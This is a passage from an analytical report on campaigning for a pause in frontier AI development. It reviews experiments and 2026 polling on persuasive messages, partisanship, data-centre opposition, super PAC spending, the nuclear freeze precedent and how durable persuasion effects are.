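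If messages about AI shift both parties by similar amounts, campaigners can use one good message for everyone, but it won't close the gap between the parties. Lower initial support in one party would also be a poor reason to give up on persuading its members. In the example at the start of this section, persuasion works as well on Republicans as on Democrats, and persuading Republicans does more to build a majority in a Republican district.

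### What tailoring adds

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how much campaigns gain by showing different messages to different people. They tested a set of advertisements on a random sample and used machine learning to estimate which advertisement worked best for which kind of person. New participants then saw either the advertisement predicted to work best for them, the one that had worked best overall, or one chosen at random.

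When all the messages were about the same policy, tailoring did at least 70% better on average than the alternatives. If the best general message raised support by 4 points, for example, tailored messages would raise it by nearly 7. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies studied, and using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message didn't help. The gain was smaller when the researchers also used tailoring to choose which policy to discuss.

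Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, adapting some of them to the reader's personal and political characteristics. The messages were persuasive, but the adapted ones were not significantly more persuasive than the others.

Tappin and colleagues chose messages by their measured effects, so these results don't support tailoring by intuition, such as sending Republicans an AI message about China on the guess that it will persuade them. The Seismic Foundation's message ranking and the dial tests with conservatives and liberals can't replace such measurements, because they recorded what people liked or found compelling, not whether the messages changed their minds.

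### Arguments from the other side's values

Moral reframing means tailoring the argument for a policy to values the audience already holds. It draws on moral foundations theory, according to which liberals judge issues mainly by whether someone is harmed or treated unfairly, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more when they read that the armed forces help poor people overcome disadvantage. In an earlier experiment, they found that conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading about pollution as a form of contamination.

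Later tests had mixed results. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) described a progressive presidential candidate to 4,138 people across two experiments. Conservatives and moderates supported him more when he justified his economic policies by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition rather than equality and social justice. This is good evidence for the technique, although one of its inventors took part in the study. The climate study in 63 countries also included a message based on loyalty, authority and purity. None of its eleven treatments raised support for climate policies by more than about 3%, so this message can't have had a large average effect, though its effect on conservatives could have been larger than the average.

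Nobody seems to have tested moral reframing in arguments for a pause. For conservatives, a campaigner might describe runaway AI agents as a threat to American businesses and families, or machines that imitate people as degrading. For liberals, the campaigner might argue that a few rich companies are imposing a risk on everyone else. Appeals to loyalty could also help opponents of a pause, who can make the patriotic argument that America should beat China to advanced AI. An experiment would need to include their appeal too.

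### Can the AI experiments detect a party difference?

None of the AI experiments described so far could reliably detect a modest difference in how supporters of different parties respond. The Oxford experiment on fearful and hopeful articles had about 300 people per group, so the margin of error on such a difference is about 16 points.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines about extinction come closest to answering this question, with about 9,300 American participants in total. If participants were divided equally among the four groups and between left and right, each group would have about 1,160 people from each side. Even with the experiments combined, the margin of error on the difference between the two sides' responses to the headlines would be almost 6 points on a yes-or-no question. The experiments also measured beliefs about AI's dangers, not support for a pause.

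A study with one message and a control group would need about 19,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the parties' responses. About 7,000 would be enough if the study also asked for participants' opinions beforehand and those answers correlated at 0.8 with the later ones. Until someone runs such a study, claims that a message about AI works especially well with conservatives, especially well with liberals, or equally well with both are guesses.

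### Outside the United States

Outside the United States, we know more about differences between countries than between parties. For example, Lundgren and Tallberg compared national preferences for safety over innovation in a seven-country experiment, but we can't tell from that comparison how the left and right within each country would respond to a message.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how answers to different questions depend on one another. Age and political orientation both helped predict attitudes to regulation, and support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate.

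The researchers sorted respondents into left, right and other, with non-voters in the last group. Germany has several parties on each side, so this division would hide any disagreement between, for example, the centre-right and the far right. The survey also measured opinions only once, so it can't show whether supporters of different German parties would respond to a message in parallel. Most of the experiments on parallel persuasion, tailoring and moral reframing took place in the United States, where two parties dominate. In a country governed by coalitions, voters may receive conflicting signals about AI from parties that govern together.

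## How does agreement become political pressure, and what happens when parties take sides?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but few of them vote on it. Officials tend to respond once an organised group can punish them for ignoring it. Opponents of data centres built that kind of pressure town by town in 2026. No group has yet done the same for a pause in training, partly because the largest groups have mostly asked for other things.

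### Expecting extinction, voting on prices

The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

Only about 2% both expected AI to end humanity and named it as one of their two issues (27 − 25). That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, about nine in ten people who expected extinction named two other issues.

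Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. But some respondents may have called extinction "likely" without meaning much by it, and others may doubt that their representative could do anything. The survey can't separate these explanations.

AI also ranked low when voters could name any issue. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). Economic issues drew 29%, and AI wasn't among the answers that reached 4%. In a spring survey of senior congressional aides, 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

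The trend was more favourable to campaigners. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that advises Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January 2026 but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* cited Blue Rose polling that showed AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, though it could still be far behind prices.

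In the midterm elections on 3 November, about a quarter of voters called AI a "crucial" factor and about half said the same of high prices, according to the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 people, reported in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres either "crucial" or "a major factor".

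| Question about AI's importance | Date (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The one issue candidates should discuss (Daniller and colleagues) | July | Below 4% |
| One of your two most important issues (The Argument) | May–June | 6% |
| A "crucial" factor in your vote (Boston 25 News) | October–November | About 25% |
| AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" (Daily Caller News Foundation) | Autumn | 56% |

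Some of the increase down the table is probably real, but much of it comes from differences in how the questions were asked. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call many of them major, and about nine in ten gave the cost of living one of the top two ratings. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that when the pollster asked for a single top issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. None of these questions measured how much voters care about slowing AI, as opposed to electricity bills or jobs.

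### From opinion to pressure

Coalition activation means getting existing groups to act on an issue by tying it to interests or loyalties they already have. A union or church knows its members and has their trust, whereas a campaign that advertises to strangers has to persuade them, find them again, and get them to act.

An organiser begins with an existing group, whose leaders reach people through meetings and mailing lists, and connects AI to something the members already worry about. The group then has to agree on a demand that an official can grant or refuse. Finally, it has to put pressure on an official who refuses, by campaigning against them, withholding money, or blocking a project. Many AI campaigns have connected AI to a group's existing worries, but agreeing on a demand and putting pressure on officials are harder.

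Residents who opposed data centres completed all four. They lived near each other and could attend the same council meeting. Many connected the buildings to higher electricity bills, an issue that helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey as early as November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). They had a simple demand, that nobody build a data centre in their community. If a council refused, they could punish it or bypass it with a ballot measure.

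Public opinion moved quickly in the same direction. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split on data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) recorded a rise in opposition from 42% in December 2025 to 63% by the following summer, while support fell from 33% to 27%. This implies that the share with no opinion dropped from about 25% to 10%, so most of the new opponents had probably been undecided rather than in favour. Opposition was highest among people with postgraduate degrees (79%) and lowest among those with a high-school education (37%).

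In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) instead counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. On either count, local opponents had set AI companies back, and had drawn supporters from both parties. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* noted in March that both progressives and Trump voters were pressuring local officials.

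### What the other groups want

Unions have members, money and a reason to worry about AI, but they don't all want the same thing. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published an AI agenda in October 2025 centred on workers' bargaining rights, retraining, and protection from automated management. Construction unions, whose members build data centres, have an interest in more being built. In a January 2026 poll of 1,800 voters for the Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), a partnership of manufacturers and the United Steelworkers, 69% worried that AI could hurt manufacturing jobs, with no difference between the parties, and 73% wanted data-centre projects to use American-made materials. A voter who fears for steelworkers' jobs may therefore want more data centres, provided they are built with American steel.

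Parents have been effective witnesses. In September 2025, parents of teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified in the Senate, and a month later senators from both parties introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. After the midterms, Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised to regulate chatbots, NDTV Profit reports. Companies could comply with such laws and still train larger models.

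Some religious leaders have come much closer to asking for a halt. Faith leaders were among those who signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. Earlier that year, two prominent evangelical ministers had urged President Trump to develop useful AI tools rapidly, but not autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. But support from religious leaders doesn't mean that their congregations will put pressure on politicians.

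Left-wing populists are behind the Sanders and Casar bill. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that after the election Casar called on the new Democratic House majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. On the right, the broadcaster Steve Bannon signed the superintelligence statement, and Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI regulation.

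The last column of this table is an inference about how far officials or companies could satisfy each group without slowing frontier training.

| Group | Main demand | What could satisfy it without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Residents near proposed data centres | Don't build here | Building somewhere else |
| Unions | Bargaining rights, retraining, work on construction projects | Labour law, contracts, purchasing rules |
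| Parents | No harmful chatbots for children | Age checks and product testing |
| Religious leaders who signed the 2025 statement | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Very little |
| Left populists | A pause, and control over AI companies | For some, taxes and job guarantees |
| Right populists | State power over AI; for some, a prohibition | For some, an end to federal attacks on state laws |

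A coalition can hold together without identical demands if its members trade support. For example, unions could support a pause in exchange for job protection in the same bill. But officials can break up such a coalition by granting the easier demands. Of these, data-centre bans are the most likely to slow training as a side effect, if enough places adopt them.

### Populist messages that help Democrats

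Blue Rose tested what happens when a party takes up these grievances. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it ran survey experiments on more than a thousand videos in the style of social-media posts. It measured how much each video increased support for Democrats and concluded that populist videos about AI raised it more than videos on other topics. Its report gives this ranking without the average effect or a margin of error.

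In the example script, a speaker claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that corporations plan to keep the profits. The speaker then promises a guaranteed new job for anyone AI replaces, protected income up to $250,000, health care and housing, and says corporations and billionaires will pay for it all.

The script treats mass automation as inevitable and offers people compensation for it, with no call to slow AI down. A viewer could be persuaded to vote for a Democrat without having any view on training runs. The tests are evidence that anger about AI can win votes for one party, not that voters support a slowdown. Using that anger to win votes may even reduce support for a slowdown if Republicans come to see concern about AI as a Democratic cause.

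*Polling as Propaganda*, from ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document. It objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis, so the experiment measured how well a false claim moves voters. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the result, since an honest version of the script might be less persuasive.

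ITIF's complaint about leading questions is also partly right. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose jobs, even if that limits companies' profits, and helping companies innovate, even if that eliminates jobs. The first option won 58% to 20%. People who think new technology creates jobs had no suitable answer.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. ITIF says the report's language about a "rigged" economy primed respondents, but Blue Rose asked its published question about a rigged system in December 2025 and most of the AI questions in March 2026. ITIF also says the report buried its most balanced result, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. But ITIF doesn't mention another question in the same report, on which 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and only 18% were optimistic.

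### Why AI hadn't divided voters

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages about AI with no party attached. In October and early November 2024, their preregistered experiment randomly divided 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy into four groups. Three groups each read a different statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and the control group read none. The optimistic statement promised growth and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

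Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions whose texts matched the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
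| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement, which is the most relevant to a slowdown, made people clearly more likely to want politicians to act but not detectably more willing to sign a petition. The margin of error on the petition result is about 2.5 points, so a small increase is possible. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did. The researchers couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read.

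The statements also brought people's views closer together. Optimists responded more to the pessimistic statement and pessimists to the optimistic one, and 52% of those who signed a petition chose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues argue that this helps explain why parties had avoided AI. Politicians look for issues that rouse their own side against the other, and talking about AI seemed to make voters more moderate and less active.

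Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, so the data support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. Part of that reduction may come from the procedure. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and the three statement groups ended up with about 2,650 to 2,770 people each, compared with 3,304 in the control group. If the groups were meant to be the same size, more people must have dropped out of the statement groups, which could have changed the mix of people who remained.

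A follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views. More importantly, the invented politician belonged to no party, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a real leader takes a side.

### How an issue becomes partisan

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about which position to take. Most people have little time to study policy, so they use these cues as a shortcut. In a 2017 experiment by Barber and Pope, Republicans who learned that Donald Trump supported a policy became more favourable to it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative. The effect was largest among those who knew least about politics.

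An issue becomes partisan as signals about where the parties stand accumulate. Politicians in one party take a position, often because a donor or an allied group wants it. News reports then identify the position with the party, and its supporters adopt it. Opponents may move the other way because of who is speaking. Merkley and Stecula (2021) found that Republicans' scepticism about climate change tended to grow after news coverage of Democratic politicians' statements on it. Once primary voters hold the party's position, candidates who disagree can lose their nomination, which keeps the parties divided.

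Trump has clearly opposed slowing AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, according to Schneier on Security. In September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. If Republicans followed him on this as they did in 2017, their support for a pause would fall.

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. If Trump persuaded a fifth of that group to switch, Republican support would drop to roughly 45%. Republicans were a third of the sample, so support among all voters would fall only from 63% to about 59%. Most voters nationally would still prefer the ban, but a Republican senator could no longer vote for it with the support of most Republican voters.

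There was little sign of such a collapse by the autumn. Most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. In July, 51% of adults told Daniller and colleagues that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. The issue with the next-highest share agreeing with neither party was the budget deficit, at 33%. The journalist Clara Ence Morse made the same point about politicians in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, saying that how liberal or conservative they are would predict their stance on abortion but doesn't reliably predict their stance on AI.

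This may be changing. On 29 September, a poll analyst quoted in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) said independents were siding with Democrats on AI and other issues. In the same poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

Arguments can still persuade people when their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave Americans persuasive messages on 24 policy issues and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position affected people's views, but the argument moved them about as much whether or not they were told the leader disagreed. An argument for a pause might therefore move Republicans as much after Trump opposes one as before, though from a lower starting level of support. However, participants heard the argument and the leader's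 position only once each, and in ordinary life they would hear Trump far more often than the argument.

### The super PACs and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which received money from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Neither network asked for a pause, so a victory for Public First is at most a victory for mandatory standards.

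Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending at at least $54 million. Stan cites a lower combined figure of $79 million, from an independent tracker that counts only House and Senate races.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected, by NDTV Profit's count | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

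These win rates are almost no evidence about persuasion, because Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, which the candidates it backed could win without the spending changing any votes.

The contested races are more informative, though each result had many causes. In a June primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

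The money doesn't seem to have made AI more popular. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good to society. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Stan quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending didn't reliably buy loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Donalds, who then supported the kind of state rules its donors oppose.

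We can't conclude that the backlash against data centres won the election for the Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but Democrats were more opposed to begin with, and about two-thirds of all voters blamed Trump's policies for inflation. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party, so those voters' agreement with the campaigners put no pressure on Republican candidates.

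No published study appears to have measured whether the super PACs' advertisements changed opinions about AI. A campaign could measure this by showing its advertisements in randomly chosen households, or in a random half of a set of similar districts, and then surveying people who were and weren't chosen to see them.

### The nuclear freeze

Americans have campaigned for a halt to a dangerous technology before. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. The demand was short enough to fit on a leaflet, and organisers spread it through existing groups, including churches, town meetings and doctors' associations. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn, ten states voted on a freeze and nine approved it.

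About seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze in polls, but most opposed one if the Soviet Union could cheat undetected. Supporters of an AI pause face the same difficulty with China, which is one reason to be cautious about polls that show high support for a pause without specifying its terms.

The nuclear freeze campaign got further than any campaign for an AI pause has. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one that October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Millions of people evidently favoured a freeze but voted for Reagan for other reasons. Many Republicans who disliked data centres likewise voted for their party in 2026.

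Campaigners never got the freeze, and historians disagree about whether the movement mattered anyway. Jeffrey Knopf argues that it pushed the Reagan administration towards arms talks. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and agreed with Reagan two years later to destroy a whole class of missiles. The campaigners also had an advantage that opponents of frontier AI lack, because Congress paid for the warheads and could have refused the money. Private companies finance most AI training, so legislators would have to pass a new restriction.

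*The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues cite as an effective warning, may have made people think more about nuclear war without increasing support for a freeze. About 100 million people watched it in November 1983. Adams and colleagues (1986) interviewed people just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Feldman and Sigelman (1985) found that the film did more to make people think about nuclear war than to change which policies they supported. The broadcast also came three weeks after the Senate vote.

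Reagan saw the film early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that he had to prevent nuclear war, but also maintain a deterrent, which to him meant building more weapons. A frightening film about advanced AI could similarly convince one viewer that America must stop developing it and another that America must develop it before other countries do.

### Does asking for a halt help the moderates?

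Some campaigners hope that demanding a halt will make mandatory standards look reasonable, which social scientists call a positive radical flank effect. Leicht doubts that it will. The demand could also have the opposite effect if the public or legislators come to associate everyone who worries about AI with the most extreme position.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical one. When the radicals used extreme tactics such as damaging property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more, and supported them more.

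In the experiments, a group with radical goals but ordinary tactics did not make the moderates more popular. A demand for a halt is a radical goal, and most of the people who make it sign letters, lobby and hold lawful marches. On this evidence, the demand alone wouldn't help campaigners for standards. The experiments don't make a case for extreme tactics either, since these usually reduce support for the people who use them.

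A study of real protests found an effect in the same direction. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists blocked the motorway around London for several days. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no control group, and people who followed the protests closely may have differed from others in ways that also made them warm to environmentalists. The protest also combined a radical tactic with a demand to end new oil and gas projects, so the study can't show whether the tactic or the demand mattered.

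All these studies measured support for moderate organisations, whereas the argument about AI concerns moderate laws. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions come close to the right test, but they don't show whether including a ban made standards more attractive. A researcher could ask half the participants to choose between standards and no regulation, and the other half to choose among standards, no regulation and a ban. Fewer people in the second group should choose no regulation if the ban makes standards look like a sensible compromise, and more should choose it if the ban makes all regulation look extreme.

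## Does persuasion survive opposing arguments and time?

Usually only part of a message's effect survives. A strong opposing argument can cancel it, and whatever remains tends to shrink over the following weeks. In most experiments on AI messages, participants read only one side and answered questions minutes later, so the results probably overstate what a campaign would achieve.

### Hearing both sides

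In a 2007 review, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave an example of how much a one-sided message can shift opinion. When a question stressed free speech, 85% of people would let a hate group hold a rally, but only 45% would when it stressed the danger of violence. In a real dispute over a rally, people would hear both arguments.

That year Chong and Druckman also published experiments with competing arguments. In one, participants considered a proposal to limit a city's growth. Some read a strong argument for it (it would save open space), some a strong argument against it (it would raise housing costs), some both, and some neither. Each argument changed opinions when people read it alone. But people who read both held, on average, about the same opinion as people who read neither. Repeating a weak argument hardly helped, and a weak argument followed by a strong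 reply could push opinion the other way.

An argument can still be worth making even if an opposing argument cancels its effect. Suppose 50% of people support a pause without hearing either argument, 56% after hearing a warning about AI, 44% after hearing an objection to a pause, and 50% after hearing both. In a test of the warning alone, support would rise by 6 points. In a debate where people hear both, support would stay at 50%, but without the warning it would have fallen to 44%.

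The order of messages also matters when days pass between them. In experiments that Chong and Druckman published in 2010, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated the first message carefully as they read it were more likely to keep the opinion they had formed.

### How quickly the effects fade

How much of an effect lasts depends on the kind of message. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised where and when a Texas governor's campaign ran about $2 million of advertisements. A week of heavy television advertising raised his support by roughly 5 points, but the effect had mostly disappeared a week later.

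The effects of newspaper opinion articles last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that about half of the initial effect remained after ten days, and that it was still detectable after a month. In a large British study of political conversations with chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) tested the effects of time and opposing arguments together. They surveyed Americans four times, starting with 2,898 people, and randomised which climate change articles each participant read. Science reporting made people's beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, including among Republicans. Both effects faded, and sceptical opinion articles weakened them further.

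The most durable result comes from doorstep conversations. Broockman and Kalla (2016) had canvassers talk to Miami residents for roughly ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, asking them to recall times when others had judged them. The reduction in prejudice lasted at least three months. Residents also remained more supportive of a law against discrimination after seeing an opposing advertisement. Reading a leaflet about AI takes much less effort than these conversations, so there is less reason to expect its effects to last as long.

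Very few studies have tested whether the effects of messages about AI last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed participants again after about two months and found no remaining effect on policy views. But their pessimistic statement had initially raised support for intervention by 6.7 points, and half of that effect could have lasted without being detected. If the 2,991 people they reached again were spread evenly over the four groups, the margin of error on each comparison was about 5 points.

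When an effect halves, a study needs about four times as many people to detect it, and all of them must answer the second survey.

### Warning people of an argument in advance

A campaign can also inoculate its audience by warning people that they will meet an opposing argument, showing them a weakened version, and refuting it. William McGuire developed the idea around 1960 by analogy with vaccines. He and Demetrios Papageorgis tested it on beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Agreement averaged 12.6 on a 15-point scale when the belief was not attacked. After an attack, it averaged 6.6 among people with no preparation, 7.4 among those who had first read supporting arguments, and 10.3 among those who had first read refutations of possible attacks.

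In a 2010 meta-analysis, Banas and Rains found that inoculated people resisted persuasion 0.43 standard deviations more than people who received no preparation, and 0.22 more than people who had read only supporting arguments.

Van der Linden and colleagues (2017) ran the test most relevant to a public controversy, with 2,167 Americans. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Some then read that 97% agree, others read a misleading petition claiming there is no consensus, and others read both, with or without a warning in between.

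| What participants read | Change in their estimate |
|---|---|
| The 97% figure | +20 points |
| The petition | −9 points |
| The figure, then the petition | About 0 |
| The figure, a general warning, then the petition | +6 points |
| The figure, a detailed refutation, then the petition | +13 points |

The petition eliminated the figure's effect, while the detailed refutation preserved about two-thirds of it. But the study measured a belief about scientists rather than support for a policy. The petition was also easy to discredit because some of its signatures were fake, whereas the objection that China would ignore a pause may well be correct, so campaigners need a real answer to it. Opponents of a pause can also use inoculation, by telling people to expect frightening stories and explaining why they think those stories are exaggerated.

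In a 1999 meta-analysis, O'Keefe found that messages that raised and refuted objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages.

### Short arguments for AI risk

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) illustrates what can happen when objections go unanswered. It surveyed around 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one short argument, rated it, and estimated again.

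The arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue their own goals, and won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The page lists counter-arguments below it, for example that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

| | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | No change |
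|---|---|---|---|
| With counter-arguments (40 people) | 7 people | 21 people | 12 people |
| Without counter-arguments (the round of 500) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

If the 28 people in the first row who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 surveys. The increase without counter-arguments is less certain because, if all 500 people answered both times, the 5-point gap between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates has a margin of error of about 5 points. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 points after arguments that were actually about AI risk.

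These were before-and-after surveys with different people in each round, so the comparison doesn't give a proper treatment effect. Grace and Young describe the survey as small and scrappy. They attribute the drop to the counter-arguments, and a reader of their article suggested following each one with a response. O'Keefe's results make it plausible that this would help, but the four rounds didn't test it. At Harvard, where Kestin and Soares discussed objections at length and Soares could answer them, the average estimate rose by about 6 points, though the audience was much more interested.

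The answer format also affected the results. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider, and some chose a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their estimates much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who chose ranges changed their answers about as often as people who typed, although they should have changed least because small shifts stay within a range.

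People who chose ranges also gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Young suspects that the options "below 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A campaign that reports such estimates needs to say which answer format people used.

Grace and Young included a dummy argument. They introduced it as a reason to think AI threatens humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. The largest round had only about 45 people per argument, so we can't put much weight on the exact ranking. But the result is another reason not to choose messages by asking people which they find compelling.

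### "China would carry on"

All the evidence on this objection comes from polls. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it was not too important or not important at all. But only 12% thought America was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were level, and 33% weren't sure. Most people therefore don't know about or don't believe in the lead that opponents warn a pause would give away. Opponents might persuade more people by warning that America would fall further behind.

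Competing with China also ranked low when people rated the government's priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called it extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reports. These ratings don't show which goal people would choose if the two conflicted.

Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if America might fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to value the lead, and most also told CBS News that America must develop AI faster than China. Majorities for a slowdown may therefore depend on not mentioning the risk of falling behind, but nobody seems to have tested this by adding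 that risk to the question for a random subset of respondents.

An older poll by the AI Policy Institute gave voters a different choice. In June 2024, TIME reported, 50% wanted America to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted America to build one as fast as possible to outpace China. Under the first option, America would be able to restrain every other country, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would accept a pause that China ignored.

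*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) examined whether rivalry with China makes people reject international oversight. In its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

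The researchers then estimated how each attitude related to people's choices, holding the other attitudes constant. The table shows their coefficients as changes in the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above" for each extra point on the ten-point scale.

| Attitude | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | US government | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leadership is important | +18% | +28% | +26% | +19% |
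| Chinese leadership is worrying | −4% (not significant) | +4% (not significant) | +14% | +11% |
| AI needs monitoring | +23% | +2% (not significant) | +12% | −9% |

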